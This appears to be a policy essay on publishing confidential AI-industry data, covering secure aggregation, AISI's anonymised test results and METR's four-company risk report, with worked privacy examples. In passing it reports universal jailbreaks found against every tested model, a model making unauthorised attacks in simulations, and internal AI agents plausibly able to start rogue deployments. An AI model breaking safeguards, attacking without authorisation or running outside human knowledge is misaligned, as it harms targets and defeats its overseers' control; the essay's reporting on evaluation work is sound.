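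On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties, including data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function. A researcher might use that access to study what ChatGPT tells people who search for voting information. Requests for data on training compute or incidents inside the company would be much harder to fit under the law. Vetted access also doesn't hide the company's identity, because readers of a published study of ChatGPT's search answers would know it was about OpenAI.

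### Twenty training runs by six developers

Suppose that the example register lists individual training runs instead of one total for each developer:

| Developer | Training compute of each run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 10, 5, 3, 2 | 50 |
| B | 14, 6, 3, 2 | 25 |
| C | 7, 3, 2 | 12 |
| D | 5, 2, 1 | 8 |
| E | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 3 |
| F | 1.2, 0.8 | 2 |

The regulator wants to publish twenty artificial runs. One popular method sorts the real records into groups of similar ones, using a decision tree, and fills each artificial record with a value drawn at random from its group. If A's five runs form a group, the computer makes five draws from 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2. The chance that the exact figure of 30 turns up at least once is

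1 − (4/5)^5 ≈ 67 percent.

With five copies of the file, the chance that the run of 30 appears in at least one rises to 99.6 percent, and everyone in the field would know whose run it was. Larger groups barely help. Even with all twenty runs in a single group, the chance for one copy is still 64 percent. The regulator could blur the values it draws, but hiding a run of 30 among runs that are mostly below 10 takes a lot of blurring.

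A looser model avoids copying. The regulator could assume that the sizes of training runs follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and publish twenty artificial runs drawn from the curve that best fits the real ones. The typical run would have about 2.9 units. The largest would usually have between 9 and 51, which reveals little about A's 30. But the total would typically be off from the true 100 by about 30, compared with 20 if the regulator added noise to the total directly. A researcher who checked whether the largest run is out of line with the others would find that it fits the curve, because the regulator drew it from the curve. Whether the researcher found a link between compute and incidents would likewise generally depend on whether the regulator had put one in the model.

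SynLBD could avoid both of these failures because its models learned from thousands of establishments in a typical industry, so no single establishment had much influence on them. A model that learns from twenty runs either depends heavily on A's runs or ignores most of what makes them interesting.

Inaccurate artificial records could still help researchers write and test code, which only requires a file with the right columns, units and gaps. The regulator can build this file from its blank reporting form and invented numbers, without using the confidential data, so there is nothing to disclose. Students could practise on the same file. Vilhuber argues that researchers will accept cruder artificial data when checks on the real data are fast. Rerunning a program on twenty rows takes seconds.

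Reviewing the answers is the hard part. Suppose a researcher uses the invented file to prepare a regression of incidents on training compute, and the regulator runs it on the six developers. A had three incidents, B had one and the others had none. The slope is about 0.65 incidents for every 10 units. Instead of releasing that number, the regulator could rerun the regression six times, leaving out a different developer each time, and release only the direction of the slope. It is positive all six times, so the pattern would not be due to A alone. But without A the result depends on B's single incident, and without either company there are no incidents left to explain.

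## Pooling figures without showing them: a study of companies' cyber losses

A statistical agency needs the real data before it can publish noisy totals or artificial records. Companies often won't hand over figures on cyberattacks, partly because whoever collects them could be hacked too. In *SCRAM*, De Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried a system that adds up companies' encrypted records of attacks and losses. Neither the researchers nor the other companies see any one company's entries.

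The general technique, secure multi-party computation, was in use before 2020. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes earlier projects that used it to run auctions in Denmark and link private databases in Estonia. The Open Data Institute's *PETs in Practice* (2024) describes its use in measuring pay gaps around Boston.

### What the companies learned

MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reported that seven companies took part, with an average of 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. Reynolds and colleagues give the number as six. The companies reported which security measures they had in place, from a standard list of nearly 200. They also reported how much each attack over two years had cost them and which measures had failed. The pooled data covered about 50 incidents.

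Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorized ports (numbered channels for network traffic), and keeping poor logs of security events. Yet every company said it had blocked unauthorized ports. A survey of defenses would have found no problem there, and only the losses showed that the blocking didn't always work. With so few incidents, though, one expensive attack could make a type of failure rank as the costliest. The team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies so that it could estimate the cost of a particular defense failing.

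The companies' staff put in much of the time the study required. Each company had to assign people to help design the questions and collect the records. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) adds that someone had to enter the data by hand on computers cut off from any network.

The MIT group later ran the system for 25 companies in one industry. They estimated that a successful attack would cost a company with average defenses $145,000, and one with defenses 30 percent below average about $779,000. The second figure comes from a model because the team had only group totals and couldn't compare well-defended companies with poorly defended ones, as researchers with each company's record could. The team describes fitting losses to defenses as "a bit of art mixed with science".

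### Adding three numbers that nobody shows

The simplest form of secure computation uses secret sharing and needs only addition. Suppose developers A, B and C from the example register want to know their combined training compute without revealing their own figures of 50, 25 and 12. They agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum, so 1,343 becomes 343.

Each company splits its figure into three numbers, called shares. A picks 417 and 802 at random. Its third share must then be 831, because 417 + 802 + 831 = 2,050, which becomes 50. B and C do the same. Each company keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

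| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 50 | 417 | 802 | 831 |
| B's 25 | 236 | 951 | 838 |
| C's 12 | 690 | 145 | 177 |
| Sum, last three digits | 343 | 898 | 846 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum at the bottom of its column. Anyone can then add the three sums:

343 + 898 + 846 = 2,087, which becomes 87.

The true total is 50 + 25 + 12 = 87. Before the announcement, A has seen only one of B's shares, 236. B's other two shares could add up to anything, so as far as A can tell, B's figure is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999. The extra digits have to be dropped because, with ordinary addition, a large share could be a sign of a large figure.

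*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed using secret sharing to add up banks' exposures, the amounts they could lose on particular kinds of investment. Banks treat these figures as trade secrets, so regulators and investors may not notice that banks across the whole system are making the same bet. Publishing the total would alert them without putting any bank at a disadvantage. Lo later helped to create SCRAM.

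In SCRAM, each company encrypts its answers and sends them to a central server instead of exchanging shares. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up the answers while they are still encrypted. The server can't read the total, which is revealed only after every company has applied its own secret key to it. Nobody can open A's entry without A's key, and A uses its key only on the total.

This takes more computing than secret sharing but far less communication. If 25 companies used secret sharing as in the table, they would have to send 25 × 24 = 600 messages before anyone could add anything. With SCRAM, each company uploads one file. Either way, a single company can block the result by refusing to take part in the last step.

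SCRAM can only add and count, but it can still show how losses are distributed. Each company enters a 1 for every incident in a given range, such as $50,000 to $500,000, and the system adds up the 1s. Companies could also produce the data for a regression this way. Each developer would privately multiply its training compute by its number of incidents, and square its compute, and the system would total the results. Those totals are enough to calculate how incidents rise with compute. But with six developers, B could work out from the total of the squares that A has at most 52 units, just as it could from a published concentration index.

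### What the answer gives away

Secure computation hides what goes in and does nothing about what comes out. If A and C cooperate, they can subtract their own figures from the total:

87 − 50 − 12 = 25, which is B's figure.

With three contributors, any two can always work out the third's figure from the answer. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026), a survey, describes these protocols as secure even against coalitions of malicious participants. That is true of the calculation, but the protocols don't limit what participants can work out from the answer.

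The output therefore needs a dominance rule or added noise, as it would if an agency had published it, but both are harder to apply here. The Census Bureau can test whether one company dominates a total because its staff can see every company's figure. In SCRAM nobody can, so the system would have to find the largest contributors while the data were still encrypted, which requires more than counting and adding. Companies could add noise before encrypting their figures, but A and C could subtract their own noise along with their own figures, so B's noise would have to be large enough to protect B alone.

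SCRAM's creators acknowledge part of the problem in Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, where they say that a larger sample would reduce the chance of revealing the size of an unusual incident. Suppose the system reports four incidents with total losses of $1.3 million, three of them between $5,000 and $50,000 and one between $500,000 and $5 million. The three small ones cost between $15,000 and $150,000 together, so the large one cost between $1.15 million and $1.285 million. In the 25-company study, the system also divided each loss evenly among the defenses that had failed. If three defenses each showed about $400,000, a reader could infer that all three had probably failed in the same attack. Anyone who had read about a big attack on one of the participants could then guess which company had suffered the loss.

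In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty showed that SCRAM's results reveal sensitive information about individual companies. The analysis used linear programming, the method statistical agencies use to audit suppressed tables. Magrefty found existing protections inadequate for such small groups and proposed two new ones.

One builds on randomized response, an old way to ask people embarrassing questions. In its classic form, each company secretly flips a coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip. A "yes" proves nothing about the company, and the researcher can correct the count for the random answers. The correction is accurate with thousands of respondents, but with six the corrected count would typically be off by about two, which is too large an error for a count that can't exceed six. Magrefty's version,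 which breaks whole numbers into yes-or-no questions, is designed to lose less accuracy.

The other method groups similar values and publishes a summary of each group. It would not help the register much, because no other developer is similar to A. If the regulator grouped A with B and published their average of 37.5, B could double it and subtract its own 25 to get A's 50. In an earlier MIT thesis, *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence (2022) also looked for an alternative to differential privacy for SCRAM, because SCRAM had few contributors and its users could tolerate little noise.

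In the 25-company study, the researchers also protected the companies by not naming the industry group. That protection wouldn't be available for a pool of frontier developers.

### Nobody can check the figures

Dekker (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Probabilistic Range Validation*, notes that protocols of this kind usually can't guarantee a correct total if participants enter wrong data. In the three-company sum, suppose C enters 2 instead of 12. The total comes out as 77, and A concludes that B and C have 27 units between them instead of 37. C can still get the true total of 87 by adding back the 10 it left out, but A and B have only the wrong total.

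Dekker's remedy is to check that each hidden entry falls within a permitted range. If the range were 0 to 100, the check would reject 112 typed in place of 12, but it would accept C's 2.

Honest mistakes are just as hard to find. One company in SCRAM's first study entered its data in the wrong format. Reynolds and colleagues explain that they can't clean the data as researchers normally would, because they never see individual records. The analysts who studied Europe's data centers could spot impossible energy figures. In an encrypted pool, those figures would have been added to the total unless the operator's own software had rejected them. Inconsistent figures would enter the total in the same way if AI developers counted their training operations differently.

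An audit could catch some of this. An auditor would compare a developer's figure with its records, such as bills from cloud companies, and then sign the figure digitally. When the developer entered its encrypted figure, it could attach a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof would show that the encrypted figure is the one the auditor signed, so the developer couldn't give one number to the auditor and another to the pool. A signature from the developer alone would add less, but it would tie the developer to a figure that investigators could check later.

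Audits require showing a developer's figures to an outsider, which secure computation was supposed to make unnecessary. But each developer could have its own auditor, so no auditor would need to see two developers' figures. Illinois already requires yearly audits of large developers, so the extra work might be small. An auditor's signature can't correct a figure the auditor got wrong or reveal an incident the company never noticed.

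They also cannot correct for an unrepresentative group of participants. The 25 companies were surprised at how small their losses were, and several suggested that companies willing to join such a study probably have better security than most. Reynolds and colleagues accept that their findings apply only to leading companies in the sector.

### What competition law allows

Rivals who exchange data can also break competition law, even if they never discuss prices. If each company knows what the others are charging or building, they can all compete less hard without an explicit deal.

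In policy statements on health care from the 1990s, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages, in which they would not normally bring a case. The statements covered hospitals and doctors, but for years American companies in other industries also used them as a rule of thumb for exchanging information safely. The table applies the safety zone's conditions to a published total of the register's training compute.

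| Condition | Example register |
|---|---|
| A third party runs the survey | Passes if a regulator or university runs it |
| At least five contributors to each figure | Passes, with six |
| No contributor above 25 percent of a figure | Fails, because A has 50 percent |
| Data more than three months old | Passes if the regulator waits |
| Recipients can't work out one contributor's data | Doubtful, because B learns that A has at most 75 units and can narrow this with public estimates |

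Leaving out A doesn't help, because B would then have 25 of the remaining 50 units, which is also half. Leaving out B as well would reduce the group to four. A yes-or-no question works better because each developer supplies only one of the six answers. The six could have counted how many of them require human review of AI-written code, though a count of zero or six would reveal everyone's answer. Age alone would have ruled out pooling figures on planned training runs.

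These conditions apply with or without encryption, because they concern what the participants receive. Encryption can make them harder to meet. SCRAM's operators, for example, could not have checked whether one company accounted for more than 25 percent of the losses.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them outdated and too permissive about information sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same in July. This did not make such exchanges illegal, but companies could no longer rely on the agencies' promise. Courts generally judge an exchange of information under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. They consider how concentrated the industry is and how recent and specific the data are. Concentration would count against a group of six developers, one with half the compute, but sharing only old, heavily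 aggregated figures would help their case.

AI companies have reason to be careful about any contact of this kind. On September 18, 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI company led by Elon Musk, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down AI development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), much of the case relies on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 calling for an industrywide slowdown, and the same day the heads of the other three companies' AI work said they agreed. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to the companies agreeing to do it together.

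A pool could become evidence in a case like this one, although the suit itself is not about pooled data and its claims are so far only allegations. Companies that have agreed to hold back need a way to tell whether the others are doing so, and a pool could give them one. If the six developers promised to do no new training for a quarter and their running total rose from 100 to 110, every company that had kept the promise would know that another had broken it. Governments might want this kind of check if they ordered a slowdown themselves.

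The antitrust risk therefore depends partly on who organizes the pool. Amodei suggested that the government mediate talks on safety between the companies, or at least give them a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies do not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. Companies that report to a regulator because the law requires it have made no agreement with one another, so a compulsory survey carries much less antitrust risk than a voluntary pool. It also gives the regulator the real figures, which it can check, so secure computation is unnecessary.

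## The UK AI Security Institute's results for unnamed models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, tests companies' models itself, sometimes before their public release, rather than relying on figures that developers report. For two years it shared the results mainly with government and the companies. In December 2025 it published a selection in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which covers more than 30 models without identifying the model or company behind any score.

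AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the public needs evidence about a technology that could change many parts of their lives. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the findings would inform policy and give government, industry and researchers a shared evidence base.

### What AISI published

Most of the charts show the best score so far, which rises only when a new model beats every earlier one. AISI describes the results as aggregated and says it does not intend to compare models or developers. It also withheld details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse.

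AISI usually gave each model ten attempts at every task. A model that succeeded three times out of ten scored 0.3 on that task, and its overall score was the average across all tasks. For many tests, AISI also measured or estimated how well human experts perform. The table gives four of the main results.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour |
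| Cyber tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9 percent completed, late 2023 | 50 percent completed |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than experts, 2022 | Up to 60 percent better than experts |
| Time to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes for "Model A" | Over 7 hours for "Model B" |

AISI concluded that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long experts estimate a person would need, was doubling at least every eight months or so. For biology, it wrote more than 280 questions, on which people with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38 percent. A model that did 60 percent better therefore scored about 61 percent. In the safeguards test, an expert looked for a "universal jailbreak", a way to get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. AISI found one for every system it tested.

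These results are now well out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, cut the estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete to 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow 5.9 times in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the old rate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to measure its limit.

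AISI has since built harder tests. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its best-defended simulated network in every completed run. The network took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to break in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

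### Unnamed in 2025, named in 2026

AISI promised regular editions of the Trends Report, but its blog listed no second edition by late November 2026. It has instead published a series of evaluations that name the models. In one of them, GPT-5.5 completed 71.4 percent of expert-level cyber tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, GPT-5.4 52.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI avoided such comparisons between developers in the Trends Report.

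AISI had named some models before 2026. It and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and AISI named three Claude models in a post three weeks before the Trends Report. In 2026, it began regularly comparing rival companies' models by name. It also named models in unflattering findings, such as its September report that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

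The May post names models without explaining why. One likely reason is that a warning is more useful if it names the model, since defenders need to know whether the public can already use that model. Another is that AISI can agree terms for publication before it starts a new test. To name models in the Trends Report, it would presumably have had to go back to several companies about two years of results it had shared privately.

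### Matching a step to a model

A maximum is one contributor's figure, whereas a total combines them all. Each step in a best-so-far line is therefore the score of a single model. Suppose the six developers in the example register release eight models in a year, and a testing body publishes only the last column of this invented table as a line on a chart.

| Release date | Model | Confidential score (percent) | Best so far (percent) |
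|---|---|---|---|
| January 14 | A1 | 20 | 20 |
| March 3 | C1 | 15 | 20 |
| April 20 | B1 | 32 | 32 |
| April 24 | D1 | 28 | 32 |
| July 9 | A2 | 45 | 45 |
| September 1 | E1 | 30 | 45 |
| October 15 | B2 | 44 | 45 |
| November 12 | F1 | 10 | 45 |

Release dates are public, and the line steps up in January and July, when only A released a model, so anyone can work out that A1 scored 20 percent and A2 scored 45. If the chart is too coarse to separate April 20 from April 24, the step to 32 could be B1's or D1's. But a testing body that shares results with companies, as AISI does, will probably have told D that D1 scored 28, and D can then work out that B1 scored 32.

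Readers can infer upper limits on some models' scores from the flat parts of the line. If the testing body tested every model, C1 scored at most 20 percent, and B's October model did not beat A's July model.

AISI's charts include details that could let readers identify unnamed models. They plot each model by its first release date, and several mark which are "reasoning models", meaning models trained to work through problems step by step. Reasoning models emerged only in late 2024, so a model marked this way and released soon afterwards could be only one of a few.

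Later publications also help readers identify the models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart from May 2026, which places o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other named models at their release dates. A reader could lay it over the 2025 chart of cyber task lengths and match the points by date. The points' heights would differ because the new chart uses an 80 percent success rate and the old one uses 50 percent.

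Even a reader who matched a score to the right model could be misled. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted its score at the original release date.

Some of AISI's charts show results for individual models without naming them. One has a separate row for each model's results in a simulated network, and another shows the five models that scored highest on tasks related to copying themselves. AISI averaged these results over attempts and tasks. Another chart plots models' persuasiveness against their training compute. For companies that keep their compute secret, AISI used Epoch AI's public estimates, so a reader could look up which model has the estimate shown.

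How much this matters depends on the test. Companies often advertise high scores, and AISI now publishes many itself. Jailbreak results are more sensitive, because naming the system that an expert broke in ten minutes would show attackers where to start. AISI discloses only that Models A and B came from leading developers, six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. In the same passage, it credits improved safeguards to measures at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so a reader might guess that one of them made Model B.

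### Averaging over models

An average over developers would hide much more than the best-so-far line, which gives A's score as exactly 45. In the invented table, the latest models from the six developers scored 45, 44, 15, 28, 30 and 10 percent, an average of about 29. B can multiply the exact average by six and subtract its own 44, which leaves a total of 128 for the other five. If B can guess the four weaker scores to within 5 points each, it can place A's score only between 25 and 65.

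Test scores are safer to publish as averages than training compute is. A has half of the register's compute but only about a quarter of the combined scores, because a score can't exceed 100 percent and most models can do some of the tasks. Subtracting the top two scores from the total leaves 83, which is 184 percent of A's 45, so the total is very safe to publish under the Census Bureau's p-percent rule.

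But the average leaves out the most important information. If A releases a model that scores 60 percent and a seventh developer enters with one that scores 5 percent, the best score rises by 15 points, but the average falls from about 29 to 27. Someone worried about the most dangerous model available would draw the wrong conclusion from the average.

A compromise is to publish the best score only twice a year. The invented line would then have two points, 32 percent for the first half and 45 percent for the second. Readers would still see the rise, but they would have four candidates for each score. A reader who knew the industry would probably still guess A for the second score, and B could confirm that it was not its own.

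### What the line can support

A best-so-far line is good evidence of how the best tested performance has changed, but it tends to exaggerate progress slightly because it never falls. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 50 percent, and each measurement has a random error of about 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 58, so the line will climb by several points even though the models are no better. An error of that size can't explain a rise from under 9 percent to 50.

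The line shows little about the gap between developers. In the invented table, B2 scored 44 percent, one point behind A2, but the line would look the same if B2 had scored 5 percent. The line also doesn't support a ranking, because a reader who matches its steps to developers learns who held the record, but not who came second or whether the lead was larger than the margin of error.

Without names, a reader also can't study the effect of a company's practices. AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found that ability explained only about 10 percent of the differences in resistance. It concluded that a system's defences depend mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. To check this from the Trends Report, a researcher would need to know who made each system and how hard that company had worked on its defences. AISI's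 tests also don't cover conduct inside the companies, which METR examined separately at four of them.

### Which models AISI tested, and when

AISI chose models released between 2022 and October 2025 that it considered frontier models and most likely to see high-stakes use. It warns that some recent models may be missing. If the testing body in the invented example had never received A2, the line would have stayed at 32 until B2 raised it to 44 in October. Readers would have seen almost the same progress three months late. Anyone matching the line to release dates would also have wrongly concluded that A2 scored no more than 32.

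Testing later versions of older models can make progress look slower than it was. Suppose the length of task that models can complete appears to rise from 10 minutes to 60 over two years. That is about 2.6 doublings, or one every 9.3 months. If the first model managed only 5 minutes when it came out, and the 10-minute result came from an updated version, the true pace was one doubling every 6.7 months. AISI acknowledges that its use of later versions may have led it to underestimate the pace of improvement.

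Results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. For its 2026 estimate, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the task length at which they start to fail. In a later study, AISI found that raising such caps changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

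In May 2026 AISI checked whether its new trend depended on any single model by dropping each one in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that no single tested model drives the trend. The check can't show how an untested model would have changed it. A reader with a list of names could at least look for prominent models that are missing.

Names also let outsiders run their own tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, which used named models and ten professional security experts. The study found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used different tasks from AISI's, so its result is useful independent support for AISI's finding of rapid progress. Another team could test the same models to check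 Lyptus's result.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports another AISI result with named models. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 cyber tasks four months after Opus came out. Because AISI named both models, a researcher could test them on other tasks to see whether the gap holds. The Trends Report estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but it used other organisations' public scores.

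Some results would be hard to check even if the models were named. AISI tested the OpenAI models on its hardest network with their cyber safeguards switched off. An outsider using the public versions would run into those safeguards, so a failed attack might mean only that the model had refused.

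## METR's report on four AI companies

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May by the nonprofit evaluator METR, covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Much of its evidence came from those companies in confidence. METR named the four companies but let them choose not to be identified with individual facts, whereas the UK AI Security Institute published test scores without saying whose models it had tested.

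### From private access to a public report

The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR added its own tests and public documents. It then took four steps:

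1. It wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company approved which non-public information about itself METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote one public report on all four.
4. It sent them a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. They also cleared the facts for publication before METR wrote its conclusions, so a company could remove a figure but couldn't block a conclusion METR reached after seeing it.

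METR concluded overall that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its access was deep enough to set this limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

METR assessed companies rather than individual models, so it did not have to time its report to a model's release. Readers therefore can't use a release date to match a fact to a model, as they can with a chart of best scores.

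METR also has to protect the four rival companies' secrets from leaks. In a post about its security, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its non-public models by codename. METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

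### What the companies could hold back

A company could have METR either redact any non-public information about it or publish the information without the company's name. A company could leave the exercise for any reason until it approved its first non-public fact for publication, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

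These terms reflect how much METR needs the companies. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it can't do them without the companies' models and data. It acknowledges that it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions because it wanted to keep good working relationships. In some cases it also left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that had little bearing on its main question.

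METR opens the report by stating that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. This works like an accountant's opinion on a set of books. If something important is missing, the accountant has to qualify the opinion, and readers know to be careful.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. It didn't note the removal of a number of "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims. The statement is therefore an assurance only that METR's own conclusions don't depend on undisclosed redactions. A researcher using the report to study how many employees can use unreleased models, for example, would get no warning if a company had removed that figure.

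### One company in four

Suppose METR writes that one company follows a certain internal practice. A reader who knows nothing else has a one in four chance of guessing which one. The four participants can do better, because each knows whether it follows the practice.

| Statement | Chance that a given company does X, to an outsider | What a company that does X learns | What a company that doesn't learns |
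|---|---|---|---|
| "One company does X" | 1 in 4 | None of its three rivals does | One of its three rivals does |
| "Two companies do X" | 1 in 2 | One of its three rivals does | Two of its three rivals do |
| "Three companies do X" | 3 in 4 | Two of its three rivals do | All three rivals do |
| "All four companies do X" | Certain | All three rivals do | No such company |

The company that does X can infer from the first statement that none of its three rivals do, although that statement looks the safest. The last statement reveals how all four companies answered, as any unanimous answer does.

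Public documents help narrow down which company a finding describes. Developers publish a "system card" with many of their models, describing how they tested the model and what safeguards it has. If the system cards of two of the four companies rule out X, an outsider who reads "one company does X" has a one in two chance of guessing which company it is. The two remaining companies can tell which it is, because each knows whether it does X itself.

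The odds are rarely even to begin with. Say that public information suggests a 60 percent chance that the first company does X, 20 percent for the second and 10 percent for each of the others, and that the companies decide independently. A company's weight is the chance that it does X divided by the chance that it doesn't. Once METR reports that exactly one company does X, the chance that it is the first is

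1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.25 + 0.11 + 0.11) ≈ 76 percent.

METR's progress report contains several phrases of this kind. One finding describes a limit on how "each company's most capable model" can reason. Because the four companies are named, readers learn a technical fact about each one's unreleased systems even if the finding leaves out the names. A fact like this is safe to publish only if every company it covers is willing to have it known.

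METR also reports that "these companies did not intentionally train" their models' reasoning to look legible. Readers again learn the same thing about each company, but METR attributes this to statements, so it is an assurance and not a test result. Such a sentence needs the consent of all four companies. If one had refused, METR could have written "three of the companies", but those three would have known which one had refused. Outsiders might also have assumed that the fourth company did train its models that way, when it may only have declined to comment.

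The third phrase does hide who is involved. METR drew on incidents "privately reported to METR by companies", without specifying there which companies or how many. Taken literally, the plural means at least two. If exactly two of the four reported incidents, an outsider guessing whether a particular company had done so would be right half the time. A company that had reported nothing would know that two of its three rivals had.

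METR combined these private incidents with others from public reports and from its own tests, but a reader can sometimes still pick out the private ones by elimination. For example, if a chart shows 30 incidents, and a reader finds 15 in system cards and recognizes 9 as METR's own test tasks, the remaining 6 must be private. The reader can then search those 6 for details that could identify the company.

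Vaguer wording protects companies better. A company that does X learns nothing about its rivals from the statement "at least one company does X." But researchers couldn't tell from it whether one company does X or all of them do, which may be what they most wanted to know.

### Which facts reach the reader

Anonymity makes it harder to tell which company did what, while requiring company approval affects which facts are published. Companies have more reason to approve facts that make them look careful and to withdraw if the findings look bad, so the published facts are not a random sample of what METR saw.

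Suppose that all six developers in the example register join such an exercise. A, B and C do X, which is embarrassing, and the others don't. B and C then leave quietly. The evaluator truthfully reports that one of its four participants, or 25 percent, does X, when the true share is 50 percent. A reader who knows that there are six developers can at least work out that between one and three do X, because the missing two might both do it or neither might. If A stays but refuses to let the evaluator mention X, the report omits it, and a reader can't tell whether that is because nobody does X.

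Companies' refusals to publish can remove true facts from the report but can't add false ones. If the underlying information is right, a claim like "at least one frontier developer does X" is true however much the companies withheld. Withholding does make claims about how common a practice is unreliable. It also undermines most comparisons, such as whether companies that do X have fewer incidents, because a company's willingness to publish may depend on both its practices and its incidents.

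What companies removed affects METR's judgment less than a reader's, because METR saw those facts and could take them into account. But METR saw only what the companies had chosen to provide, and readers have to trust that it weighed the removed evidence properly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which the lead writer of METR's report wrote in a personal capacity, argues that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Auditors can check a company against a settled standard, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it.

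An evaluator could disclose how much the companies withheld without revealing what it was. For example, it might report that the companies approved 31 of the 40 non-public facts it asked to publish. Researchers would then know that almost a quarter had been removed, but they couldn't reconstruct the missing nine. The evaluator could also state how many companies had started the exercise. With so few candidates, though, reporting that five joined and four finished would immediately lead people to try to identify the fifth.

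That search could easily lead to the wrong answer. METR's home page lists Amazon, alongside the four companies in the report, as a past partner in pilot risk assessments. Nothing there shows that Amazon took part in this one, and the listing may refer to other work. A reader who took it as proof that Amazon had quietly withdrawn would be accusing the company without real evidence.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

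By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, though the terms were contentious. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they worried about leaking trade secrets. The information they most wanted to protect was often relevant to judging a model's risks.

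Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see much more and tell the public what they conclude, though their publication rights vary.

| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | What it can remove |
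|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report | No | Any non-public fact about itself, or its name |
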